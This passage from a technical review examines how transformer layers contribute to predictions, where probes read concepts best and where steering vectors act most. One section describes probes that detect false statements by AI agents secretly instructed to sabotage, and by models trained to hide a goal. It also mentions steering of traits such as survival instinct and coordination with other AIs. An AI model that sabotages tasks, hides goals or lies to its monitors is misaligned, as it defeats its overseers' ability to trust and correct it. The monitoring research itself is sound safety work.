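| LayerNorm Scaling | about 0.3 | 16.7 |
| LayerRoPE | 4 | 14.0 |

LayerNorm Scaling helps here, unlike in the larger model that Kapl and colleagues trained. But the model with the longest stream predicts best. In separate tests of very deep, narrow models, those with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while those with LayerRoPE improved almost steadily up to 512. Srivastava and Kanan also report that models trained with LayerNorm Scaling learn multipliers that largely undo the scaling.

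A residual stream with a large magnitude isn't harmful in itself, since every layer normalises its copy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides the accumulated stream by the square root of the number of additions. This keeps the numbers small but leaves each addition's share of the total the same.

A larger comparison suggests that the cause is the sum itself rather than the normalisation. In *DepthBench*, which shares an author with *The Curse of Depth*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 400 million parameters in ten designs, making the models with more layers narrower. With Pre-LN, the loss rose from 2.759 at 16 layers to 2.782 at 32, and LayerNorm Scaling and other changes to normalisation brought little or no consistent benefit from depth. Two designs improved steadily with depth. One has several parallel streams that mix freely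 (2.729 to 2.699), and the other gives each layer its own weighted mixture of all earlier outputs (2.751 to 2.718).

In the 32-layer versions, Wang and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and counted how often this changed a later layer's addition by more than 45%, leaving out skips in the first quarter of the network. Changes this large occurred in about 1% of layer pairs with Pre-LN, 7% with parallel streams and 16% with the weighted mixture. Layers depended on each other more with parallel streams than with Pre-LN, but deleting a single layer still barely lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy in most cases.

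Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, trained a modified Post-LN model with more than 1,000 layers and reported that the design outperformed Pre-LN at every depth from 64 layers up. In *DepthBench*, that design's late layers depended on each other no more than Pre-LN's did. So Pre-LN and older Post-LN models do differ, but the growth of the residual stream explains at most part of the difference.

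### Averaging over similar layers

In a 2016 study of image networks, Veit and colleagues offered another explanation, treating a residual network as an ensemble of many shallower ones. A signal can pass through a layer or skip it, so two layers give four routes and 32 layers give about 4.3 billion. Half of these routes skip any given layer. If the output is something like an average over routes, removing one layer shouldn't change it much. The comparison is loose because layers are nonlinear and the routes' contributions don't simply add up.

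Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, give the idea a measurable form. They split a model's loss into parts due to limited width m, limited depth n and limited training data D, plus a floor that no model can get below:

loss = a/m^α + b/n^β + c/D^γ + floor

In a fit to about 200 data points reconstructed from the Chinchilla scaling study, the part of the loss due to limited depth is proportional to 1/(number of layers)^β, with β = 1.2 ± 0.3. Doubling the number of layers therefore roughly halves that part of the loss.

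Averaging would produce this. If the errors of n layers are independent, the typical error of their average falls as 1/√n. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the loss due to this error falls as 1/n. The formula fits closely, with an average error of 0.4%, but it has seven free parameters, and Liu and colleagues proposed it without deriving it from first principles.

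Their measurements of hidden states also fit averaging. In the 24-layer Pythia 410M, the hidden states of 99.6% of tokens turn by a similar angle in each middle layer, about 26°. In deeper Pythia models, the angle per layer shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. If deeper models used their extra layers for additional steps, we would expect the early layers to be similar across models, with the new steps added after them. The remaining 0.4% are mostly the first tokens of documents, which barely turn in the middle layers, as expected if their vectors are as long as the ones behind attention sinks.

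The even turning conflicts with the simple version of norm growth, because in the toy model the angle would fall from 35° at the third layer to 12° at the 24th. In Pythia 410M, the middle layers hardly change the stream's length either. To turn a vector without lengthening it, a layer has to remove part of it as well as add to it, which fits the erasure that Csordás and colleagues inferred in the first half of Llama.

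The 1/n law is compatible with stages of computation, because averaging could happen within separate groups of layers rather than across the whole network. Liu and colleagues find that the first and last layers turn the residual stream much further than the rest, and they accept that the middle could contain a few such groups, each with a different job.

### Averaging or refining?

Layers could also work by refinement, where each layer reads the current estimate and reduces its error. When the model runs undisturbed, the prediction approaches its final form gradually under both refinement and averaging, so a smooth logit-lens curve doesn't show which is happening.

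Disturbing the model can show whether its layers are averaging or refining. Suppose four layers move a number from 0 toward 1. In the averaging version, each layer adds 0.25 regardless of the current value. In the refining version, each layer halves the remaining distance.

| | Averaging | Refining |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed result | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| One layer deleted | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 subtracted after the second layer | 0.60 | 0.84 |

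The refining layers make up for most of the deleted layer's contribution and remove three quarters of the edit, while the averaging layers correct neither disturbance. One could tell the two apart in a real model by deleting a layer and checking whether later layers add more of what it used to add. In the layer-skipping test by Csordás and colleagues, there was little change of any kind in the second half of Llama, which favours averaging there. The changes were much larger for the first half, but the test measured only their size, so later layers could have been correcting for the skipped layer or simply depending on its output.

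Liu and colleagues test a narrower form of refinement, in which the hidden state follows a smooth path and each layer takes one step along it. Neighbouring steps should then point in similar directions, but in Pythia they are nearly perpendicular to each other.

The loss should also fall faster with depth. With n steps along a smooth curve, each step has an error of about 1/n². If the errors are independent, n of them add up to about √n/n², or 1/n^1.5, and squaring this gives a loss of about 1/n³. The researchers tested this on small networks of 6 to 48 layers trained to imitate a 128-layer one. When all 128 layers had the same weights, which makes the path smooth, the exponent rose to about 3 by the end of training. When the weights were independent, the exponent stayed near 1, and neighbouring updates were nearly at right angles, as in Pythia.

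Liu and colleagues point out that the smooth case also gave an exponent near 1 early in training, and that the exponent stayed there much longer when the target probabilities were concentrated on a few outputs. Next-token probabilities are often concentrated like this, so the exponent alone doesn't rule out smooth refinement in a model that hasn't finished learning. The directions of the updates are better evidence. Neither result rules out error-correcting refinement, because the corrections needn't follow a smooth path.

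### When later parts compensate

Work on self-repair provides evidence for error correction. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention parts from the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on factual prompts and found that later parts compensated. If this is common, the effect of deleting a component understates what it does in the intact model.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. They replaced that output with the head's output on unrelated text and compared two changes:

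self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and the score falls by only 0.2 without it, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

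The final normalisation does part of the repair without any later head or MLP. Removing a head whose output points along the residual stream shortens the last hidden state, so the normalisation scales up what remains. If the correct token has a score of 15 and the remaining vector comes out 2% larger, the score gains 0.3, which reduces a drop of 0.5 to about 0.2.

On the tokens where a head matters most, this effect makes up for roughly 30% of the head's direct effect, on average, across many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough. The raw ratios were so erratic that they had to clip each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, and setting negative values to 0 raises the average.

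Another part comes from neurons that normally work against the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score drops by only 0.3. When one late head was removed from the 7-billion-parameter Llama, the single neuron that compensated most made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined.

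Rushing and Nanda suggest that refinement could partly explain this. If a head performs a task and thereby cancels the signal that the task still needs doing, a later head capable of the same task will perform it when the first is missing. Consistent with this, they found heads in GPT-2 Medium that contribute less when they receive their own output as input. But other heads contribute more in that situation, and the model doesn't seem to compensate at all for the loss of heads that look back at the previous token or continue repeated sequences.

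### How large is an ablation?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like a reaction to damage was already happening in the intact model. They showed four instruction-tuned models (7 to 9 billion parameters) pairs of statements, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

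They then set those neurons to a series of values on a scale λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal value, at −1 it has the value it takes for the opposite statement, and at 0 it is halfway between and carries no information about the verdict. For each of 81 later components, they measured the contribution E to the verdict and fitted a straight line:

E(λ) = own + g·λ

The slope g differed reliably from zero in 68 components. Of these, 52 had a negative slope and opposed the signal, and 16 had a positive slope and passed it on. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the values at ±0.5 with a median error of 9% of each component's range. A backup that switched on only after damage would produce a bend instead of a straight line.

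The scale also shows how a standard ablation can exaggerate repair. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 for a true statement and −1 for the false one. The uninformative value is 1, halfway between them. Setting the neuron to 0, as many researchers do, gives λ = −0.5, which pushes it towards "false". A later component with own = 0 and g = −0.2 contributes −0.2 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and +0.1 when the neuron is set to 0. The apparent repair is then 0.3 instead of 0.2, and the extra 0.1 arises because the ablation moves the neuron past its uninformative value.

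Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation to normalisation, far below the 30% from Rushing and Nanda, which is a share of the direct effect instead. The interventions also differ, since moving a neuron towards its value for the opposite statement need not shorten the stream. The straight-line result comes mainly from one task read at one token, and from components chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth. In GPT-2 Small, on a task that involves completing a sentence with the right name, seven of the ten heads tested followed a line, all seven with negative slopes.

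Self-repair probably isn't the main reason that a model tolerates losing late layers, because skipping one in Llama mostly doesn't change what the others add. This argument doesn't apply to the normalisation effect, which needs no change in any later layer.

### What would happen to an edit made halfway

We can apply these explanations to steering by running a model with and without an edit and tracking the difference between the two hidden states from layer to layer. The difference can persist at its original length. It can also keep that length but become a smaller share of the residual stream as the stream grows, which is called dilution. Later layers can also add something that opposes the difference, which is called correction.

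| Explanation | Prediction for the edit |
|---|---|
| Norm growth | It persists, because deep layers pass small changes through almost unaltered, but the growing stream dilutes it. |
| Averaging | It persists and becomes one contribution among many, unless it changes what the later layers read and shifts all their estimates together. |
| Refinement | Later layers correct it if it conflicts with the result they are working towards. |
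| Self-repair | Later components correct part of it, by an amount that varies between tokens. |

Dilution depends on how the researcher sets the steering strength. In the toy model with additions of length 1, the stream has length 4 after 16 layers, and an edit of length 4 at right angles to the stream turns it by 45°. By layer 64 the rest of the stream has length 8, so the edit turns it by only 27°. Making the same edit at layer 64 would also turn the stream by 27°, so the choice of layer makes no difference to the final angle if the edit doesn't change what later layers add. But if the researcher scales the edit to the length of the stream, the edit at layer 64 has length 8 and turns the stream by 45°. Late layers can therefore look better in a comparison just because of how the researcher set the strength.

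Whether later layers correct an edit depends on what the edit changes. If it alters a provisional answer while other positions still hold the evidence for the original answer, refining layers can restore the original. If it replaces an intermediate result that later layers use, those layers should compute from the new value, as happened when Anthropic's researchers changed the 21 in Claude Opus 4.5's arithmetic.

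The measurements by Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the strength of an edit also affects how much later components oppose it. Within the range of values a neuron normally takes, opposition grew in proportion to the change. Beyond that range it levelled off, so a larger edit would meet proportionally less opposition. However, Ahmad and colleagues altered neurons the model already uses for the verdict, and a steering vector may point in a direction that no later component is set up to oppose.

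## Where probes read concepts best

To find the best layer for reading a concept, researchers run probing sweeps, which compare how accurate probes from different layers are on new texts. Pruning studies can't identify that layer.

### Middle layers against the last one

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used each layer's hidden states as embeddings (vectors that represent a whole text) and tested them on 32 tasks from MTEB, a public benchmark. The tasks involve classifying, grouping or ranking texts. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and the non-transformer Mamba. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. Averaged over the tasks, the best layer outscored the last by 2 to 16 percentage points and was often near the middle.

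The averages are better evidence than the count of tasks. With two dozen intermediate layers to choose from, one will often beat the last layer on a single task by luck, but luck is very unlikely to produce an average lead of 16 points across 32 tasks.

Skean and colleagues explain the result by compression, which they measure by the entropy of a text's hidden states. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the variation along each direction, the entropy is

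S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Entropy is 0.69 when the hidden states are split equally between two directions, and 0.06 when the shares are 99% and 1%. In Pythia, entropy dips in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues infer that these layers have discarded low-level noise but still hold the information the tasks need, whereas the last layer has specialised in predicting the next token. In Pythia 410M, entropy and their other measures of the hidden states correlated strongly with task scores.

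The compression half of this explanation is doubtful. The dip looks like the compression valley that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced to one extremely long vector at the first token. If they are the same, the dip is weak evidence about whether the other tokens' vectors have lost any noise. BERT also counts against this explanation, because an intermediate layer beat its last one even though its entropy stays high throughout.

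The specialisation half has more support, some of it from image models. Skean and colleagues found that accuracy rose all the way to the last layer in four image models that don't predict the next patch of an image, but peaked in the middle in a fifth model that does. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, found that intermediate layers sometimes did best even in models that don't predict the next patch. But they also fine-tuned an image model on the data they were probing. Before fine-tuning, middle layers did best on data unlike the model's training data. Afterwards, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layer. So the last layer seems to suit whatever the model was last trained to do, and a probe for anything else may do better on an earlier layer.

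### Peaks, plateaus and late rises

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2017 and found that accuracy increased with depth, but they studied image networks trained for a single task. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to look for places and dates in language models (*Language Models Represent Space and Time*), and Marks and Tegmark used them to look for the difference between true and false statements (*The Geometry of Truth*).

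A newer sweep for truth covers seven sizes of Qwen2.5. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports probes that read the last token and learned from 100,000 labelled examples:

| Model size | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth | Drop in error from last layer to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.084 |
| 1.5B | 28 | 18 | 0.64 | 0.085 |
| 3B | 36 | 27 | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| 7B | 28 | 19 | 0.68 | 0.049 |
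| 14B | 48 | 31 | 0.65 | 0.022 |
| 32B | 64 | 45 | 0.70 | 0.025 |
| 72B | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | 0.018 |

These curves have a clear peak, after which the error rises again at every model size. The peak is well past the middle, so probing at half depth would miss it. Using the last layer instead of the best one increases the error much less in the larger models, perhaps partly because their errors are smaller to begin with.

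*Knowing Before Answering* (2026), which studies systems that look up documents before answering, found a similar hump in most of its 16 models, with the peak in the middle or upper-middle layers. Two models peaked unusually early. One is tiny and only partly a transformer, but the other, OLMo 3.1, has 32 billion parameters, so small size can't fully explain the early peaks.

In other studies, probe performance improves and then stays roughly level. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), probes estimated how many more tokens Qwen3-4B would write while solving a maths problem. Their error fell mostly in the middle third of the layers and stayed flat in the upper third. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) probed a robot-control model for how far the robot had got with its task. The signal was absent from the first five of 18 layers, appeared over the next two and held steady until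 it dropped at the last layer. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) probed for whether a model can solve a given maths problem. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, performance peaked at about layer 16, then levelled off or declined slightly.

Probe accuracy sometimes keeps rising until the last layer or close to it. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) probed diffusion language models, which revise a whole text repeatedly instead of writing it from left to right. Accuracy on sentiment levelled off in the upper layers, while accuracy on topic peaked later, at layer 23 of 28 in one model, layer 28 of 32 in another and the last layer of a 12-layer model.

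Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, report that probe accuracy also climbs with depth in GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium, reaching nearly 90% in the final layers of GPT-2 Medium. This is weak evidence because the probes only classified made-up prompts as being about sentiment, addition or a fact, which is probably easy to do from the wording alone. They also report that accuracy in the smaller DistilGPT2 peaks both "in the middle layers" and around layers 5 to 6, although that model has only six layers.

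Probe accuracy doesn't always peak late in small models. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) probed each layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT for social bias, and layer 1 or 2 was best in five of eight combinations of model and bias type. The last layer was never best. The early peaks make sense if the bias shows in particular words, since the early layers still represent those words fairly directly. In an easier version of the test, probes were almost perfect at every depth, so the choice of layer hardly mattered.

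The shape of the curve depends on what the probe has to detect, how hard the test is, and probably which tokens the probe reads. At the last token, the model must predict the next token, which may crowd out other content in the final layers. Averaging over all tokens dilutes that effect. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) therefore treats each combination of model, dataset, task, token-pooling method and probe type as a separate curve, and sorts 617 of these curves into early, middle and late peaks.

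The choice of layer can matter more when a probe is tested on unfamiliar subjects. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) trained probes to recognise questions that lack information needed to answer them. The probes were measured by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When test questions resembled the training questions, AUROC was between 0.885 and 0.934 at every layer after the embedding in four models. When the questions came from a subject area absent from training, only one to four layers came within 0.02 of the best AUROC. A monitor has to work on unfamiliar inputs, so similar scores across layers on familiar ones are not much help in choosing its layer.

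The best layer for reading a concept can differ even between models of nearly the same size. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the ethical framework behind a model's reasoning and found the best layer at 78% of the depth in a 70-billion-parameter Llama and at 21% in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen. The real difference may be smaller, because 26 of Llama's 81 measured layers were nearly as good as its best one. In Qwen, training failed for 23 probes in the last third of the model, so we don't know how readable the framework is there.

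### Probing inside a layer

All these sweeps read the residual stream between layers. Odonnat and colleagues probed eight points in each layer, including the attention output, the neuron activations and Norm(m), the rescaled copy of the stream that the MLP reads. For the language models, they ran more than 54,000 tests on nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The tests used 24 text-classification tasks in 31 languages, and represented each text by the average of its token vectors.

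The usual choice, the residual stream after the last layer, was never the best. Norm(m) was the best place to read in all but one model, at a depth of about 70% in Qwen3 and 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. Reading it at 60% in every model gave these accuracies:

| Where the probe reads | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3 1B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, last layer | 57.6 | 56.6 | 59.9 | 61.5 |
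| Residual stream, 60% of depth | 58.3 | 55.5 | 61.3 | 62.6 |
| Norm(m), 60% of depth | 61.1 | 58.6 | 62.3 | 64.2 |
| Best position found | 61.6 | 58.6 | 62.8 | 64.3 |

Averaged over the nine models, Norm(m) at 60% captured 86.0% of the improvement from the first row to the last, while searching every layer for the best residual stream captured only 39.3%. Much of the improvement that a sweep over depth misses therefore comes from where inside the layer the probe reads.

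The 86.0% needs some discounting because Odonnat and colleagues chose Norm(m) and 60% after seeing the results on the same models and tasks. A new model would probably gain less. However, the best position is the one that scored highest of a couple of hundred candidates on the test data, which exaggerates the available gain and so makes the 86.0% too low.

It is also unclear whether Norm(m) holds anything that the residual stream doesn't. Normalisation may help only because states are averaged over tokens. Suppose a text has two tokens with states (10, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (5, 0.5), in which the second token almost disappears. If we scale both to length 1 first, the average is (0.5, 0.5). Normalising each token of the ordinary residual stream before averaging would test this explanation. If that closed the gap, the difference would come from how the data was prepared rather than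 from where the model keeps its information.

### Reading several layers at once

A probe can read several layers at once. In *How Much is Left?*, a probe that read all of Qwen3-4B's layers together had a lower error than any of the single-layer probes. Several safety monitors now read multiple layers too.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built probes that detect when a model states something it has reason to believe is false. They trained the probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on AI agents that had secret instructions to pursue a side task, such as sabotage. After each step an agent took, they added a question like "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the answer, once as "No." and once as "Yes." The difference between the probe's two scores shows how much more "No." looks like a lie than "Yes." does.

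All their probes read the same six depths: 0.3, 0.42, 0.55, 0.67, 0.8 and 0.9. The simplest design trains one linear probe per layer and averages the six scores. The two most elaborate ones combine the layers, and many tokens, before giving a single score. On held-out examples from the training collection, run through the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the results were:

| Probe | AUROC | Parameters (millions) |
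|---|---|---|
| Linear, one layer (mean of six) | 0.925 | 0.004 |
| Small neural network, one layer (mean of six) | 0.956 | 1.0 |
| Covariance probe, six layers and many tokens | 0.997 | 3.2 |
| Small transformer, six layers and many tokens | 0.998 | 7.3 |

This isn't a clean comparison of one layer with six, because the first two rows average over good and bad layers instead of picking the best, and the last two designs also see more tokens and have more parameters. The advantage also shrank on the sabotage test, where the first two designs averaged their scores over the layers. All four designs scored within 0.05 of each other in the larger models except Kimi K3, where the joint designs reached 0.98, against 0.89 for the linear average and 0.94 for the small networks.

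In models of up to 550 billion parameters, far larger than most in this field, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes found some trace of false statements at every depth tested from 0.3 to 0.9. This result, the most useful one for choosing a layer, was a by-product. They had planned to drop any layer whose probe barely learned, with a training loss above 0.6 (guessing gives 0.69), but the highest loss was 0.51.

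*Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher, 2026) compares the best single layer with a small graph network that reads multiple layers. The layers' vectors exchange information before the network classifies the text. Across four models and five classification tasks, the network beat the best single layer by 25 percentage points on average.

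Most of that gain doesn't require several layers. The paper also reports results for a small neural network trained on the last layer alone. Averaged over the same 20 combinations, the best single layer scored about 63%, the network on the last layer 80% and the graph network 88%. The network on the last layer beat the best single layer in 19 of the 20 cases. So the last layer still held plenty of relevant information, but in a form that a simple classifier couldn't use well. When linear probes do worse towards the last layers, the information may have changed form rather than been lost.

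### Reading what the output already shows

A probe can also be accurate without adding anything to what the model's output already shows. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, studied probes that predict a model's loss on each token. Such probes could warn of errors. But loss tends to be high when the model's top choice has a low probability, so a probe could predict loss well by measuring only that probability, which is already visible in the output.

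Carmichael ranked all the tokens by probe score, loss, top probability and length of the hidden state. He removed the parts of the probe score and loss rankings that could be predicted from top probability and length, then correlated what remained. In the smallest GPT-2, the correlation was 0.514 before these controls and 0.289 after them. It fell to 0.211 when he also controlled for how spread out the output probabilities were. Across 14 models, controlling for top probability and length removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation (range 44 to 76%).

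A stricter test keeps the two basic controls and adds a third, the prediction of a small network trained on the last layer. In GPT-2, which has 12 layers, a correlation of 0.14 remained at layer 8, so the middle of the model contained information that this network couldn't recover from the last layer.

The correlation that remains after the basic controls varies a lot between models. In the Pythia family, it is about 0.10 in all three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer, and between 0.21 and 0.38 in the other six. Size doesn't explain this, because the correlation is 0.25 in the 1-billion-parameter model but about 0.10 in both the 410-million and 1.4-billion ones. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.31 early in training, even as the model's predictions kept improving. In Qwen2.5, it stays between 0.21 and 0.28 from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In Llama,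 it is 0.29 at 1 billion parameters but only 0.09 at 3 and 8 billion.

In most of the models that keep the signal, it is strongest between 53% and 81% of the depth, much like truth in Qwen2.5. In models where the signal has collapsed, it does not recover at any layer. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the first layer is nominally the best, but only because the curve is flat and some layer has to score highest.

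The paper's evidence doesn't fully support its title. No other Pythia model has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so we can't tell which of the two matters, or whether something else about these models does. Mistral 7B has the same width and number of layers and heads as the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but keeps 0.31, so training must matter too. The 60.3% applies only to predicting the loss, and the share could be quite different for a concept like deception.

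The worry also applies to lie detection. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with the probabilities that the model itself assigned to admitting or denying a lie. On eight models trained to hide a goal, the median AUROC was 91.3% for these probabilities and 90.8% for the small-transformer probe. But on the sabotage test, with the false-alarm rate held at 1%, the best probe caught more bad steps than the probabilities did in each of the three largest models.

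Conversely, a probe can find information that the model's answer doesn't reflect. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) examined trials in which Pythia 1.4B chose the wrong one of six candidates. Late in training, a probe still ranked the right candidate first in 225 of these trials. In 147 of those 225, the model's output gave the right candidate less than the one-in-six share expected by chance. The output scores might still contain the answer in a less obvious pattern, but the model wasn't using it to answer.

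### The best of 32 layers looks too good

Reporting the best layer from a sweep tends to overstate its accuracy, because the highest score is partly due to chance. Suppose a concept is equally readable at all 32 layers of a model, with a true accuracy of 80%. If each probe is tested on 400 texts, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 32 measurements will on average be about 2.07 standard errors above the true accuracy. The best layer will therefore appear to reach about 84%, and chance alone will determine which layer it is.

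Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, describe this as a general problem with picking the best of several candidates. In practice, the errors of different layers are not independent, because researchers usually test every layer on the same texts and neighbouring hidden states are similar. If every pair of layers has errors with correlation r, the expected excess is

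2.07 · (standard error) · √(1 − r)

With r = 0.75, it falls from 0.04 to 0.02. That is still about as large as the whole advantage of the best layer over the last one in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. (That advantage is probably real, since the same pattern appears at all seven sizes, but a single sweep wouldn't establish it.)

*Valuing Winners* (2026) shows in simulations of randomised experiments that the excess is largest when samples are small and the candidates nearly tie. Many layers nearly tie on a plateau, so the position of the "best layer" is least informative for concepts that probes can read across the widest range of depths.

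Choosing the layer on the test data can inflate results enough to reverse conclusions. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested 36 combinations of model and dataset, using models of brain recordings rather than language. Choosing the layer on separate validation data instead lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. An intermediate layer's apparent advantage over the model's output became a deficit in nine combinations and remained in 11. The largest remaining advantage also appeared in an untrained copy of the model with random weights, so it came from the model's design rather than its training.

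This problem is easy to avoid. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) splits the training data into five parts, then repeatedly trains a simple probe on four of them and tests it on the fifth. It picks the layer with the highest AUROC out of 32, or the earliest if several tie. Because the evaluation data play no part in the choice, the choice can't inflate the evaluation scores. *Knowing When Not to Answer* instead picks whichever of 33 to 65 layers scores best on each new subject area, but treats the resulting scores as upper limits.

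## Where steering vectors change behaviour most

In a steering sweep, researchers add a vector at each layer in turn and measure how far the model's behaviour moves. The common advice to steer near the middle comes largely from one such sweep, which Panickssery and colleagues ran on Llama 2 chat models in 2023.

### The sweep behind the middle-layer rule

They called their method contrastive activation addition (CAA). Besides sycophancy and refusal, they steered hallucination, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), survival instinct, coordination with other AIs and a preference for immediate rewards. They built a separate vector for each behaviour at each layer, added it with a multiplier of +1 or −1, and measured the probability of the multiple-choice answer that shows the behaviour.

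In the 7-billion-parameter model, the effect peaked around layer 13 of 32 and was weak towards both ends. In the 13-billion-parameter model, it peaked around layer 14 of 40. The layer number was nearly the same in both models, while the relative depth differed more (0.41 and 0.35), but two models are too few to show which of these stays fixed in general. Ali and colleagues later found that steering worked best at early to middle layers of Llama 2 models too, and had less effect on larger models.

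Each layer in a sweep like this gets its own vector, so a weak result at layer 28 could mean that the vector is poor or that layer 28 is a poor place to steer. Panickssery and colleagues also tried the layer-13 vector at other layers. It worked at many of them, and at some earlier layers even better than at layer 13, but its effect fell sharply from about layer 17 onwards. They suggest that by then the model has already used the information that the vector changes. Part of the pattern may instead arise because activations are larger in later layers, so the same vector changes them proportionally less.

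### The same strength is a different push at each layer

Because layers rescale what they read, what counts is how far an edit turns the residual stream, and a fixed edit turns it less as the stream gets longer. Here are some made-up lengths, with the edit always at right angles to the stream:

| Layer | Length of the stream | Turn made by an edit of length 5 | Edit needed for a turn of 27° |
|---|---|---|---|
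| 2 | 1 | 79° | 0.5 |
| 16 | 5 | 45° | 2.5 |
| 30 | 25 | 11° | 12.5 |

At layer 2, an edit of length 5 almost replaces the hidden state, and at layer 30 it barely moves it. A sweep with this fixed length might find gibberish early, a change in behaviour in the middle and nothing late, even if all three layers were equally good places to steer. To make the pushes comparable, one can scale each to the length of the state it changes:

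new h = h + a·‖h‖·v

Here v has length 1 and ‖h‖ is the length of h. With a = 0.5, the edit turns the stream by 27° at every layer.

This formula has its own bias, because dilution favours late layers. In models with an attention sink, the first token's vector is unusually large, so the edit there would be equally oversized. Leaving out that position or using the typical length of the other states avoids this problem.

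CAA follows neither convention. Its vector is the whole gap between the two group averages, so a multiplier of 1 means one full gap at every layer. But the gap can be tiny relative to the stream at one layer and large at another. If the averages are 0.05 apart at layer 2 in the table above and 5 apart at layer 16, the same multiplier turns the stream by 3° at layer 2 and 45° at layer 16. A weak result at an early layer may then show only that the model hasn't separated the two groups yet, and a larger multiplier might have worked.

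A fairer sweep would try many strengths at each layer and compare how much each layer can change behaviour for the same loss of quality. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, recommend such a search for choosing the strength at a single layer. One could extend it to the choice of layer, but this would take much more compute.

### Stronger pushes and erratic early layers

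Taimeskhanov and colleagues also worked out what happens as the strength grows. Their theory uses a very simple model that has one freely learned vector per context and an output matrix that turns this vector directly into token scores. A concept is a set of tokens. For each token z, they define

M(z) = average log-probability of z after texts with the concept − average after texts without it

If the model has learned its training data perfectly, adding *a* times the difference of averages raises each token's score by a·M(z), apart from a constant that the softmax cancels. In the following invented example, someone steers towards joy and the next token can only be one of three words:

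| Strength a | "fine" (M = 0) | "happy" (M = 2) | "ecstatic" (M = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 4 | 0% | 14% | 86% |

As steering towards joy gets stronger, "happy" becomes more likely and then less likely, because "ecstatic" overtakes it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern, while the concept's total probability keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. Moderate steering therefore makes several joyful words likely, while very strong steering makes the model repeat a single word.

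The theory also gives the cost of a small push in cross-entropy, the model's average loss on ordinary text:

increase in loss ≈ ½·a²·(variance of M)

The variance weights tokens by their probability. Doubling a small push quadruples the damage, and pushing away from the concept does as much damage as pushing towards it. He and colleagues used the same relation between score changes and predictions for pruning. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always makes the model worse overall. This follows almost directly from their assumption of perfect training, since any change to a perfect prediction makes it worse. But they also found the predicted U-shape when they tested eleven real models, from a one-layer GPT to models with 8 billion parameters, on a million tokens of web text.

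In a real model, there are layers between the edit and the output. Each of them normalises what it reads, so there is a limit to how much it can add in response, however large the edit. If *a* is large enough, the edit outweighs everything else in the stream and the prediction approaches

softmax(W·Norm(v))

where W is the output matrix. The prompt no longer matters. This is the logit lens, applied to the steering vector instead of a hidden state.

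That may explain why early layers give erratic results. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered strongly at middle and late layers, the tokens that rose to the top mostly fitted the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy. At early layers, tokens rose and fell in the same way, but fewer were related to the concept. Early steering vectors probably have the same problem as early hidden states, which the logit lens often decodes into unrelated fragments. With weaker steering, how later layers respond to the edit matters more, and an early edit has more layers after it. The simple theory leaves out these responses, and it fitted worst for early layers.

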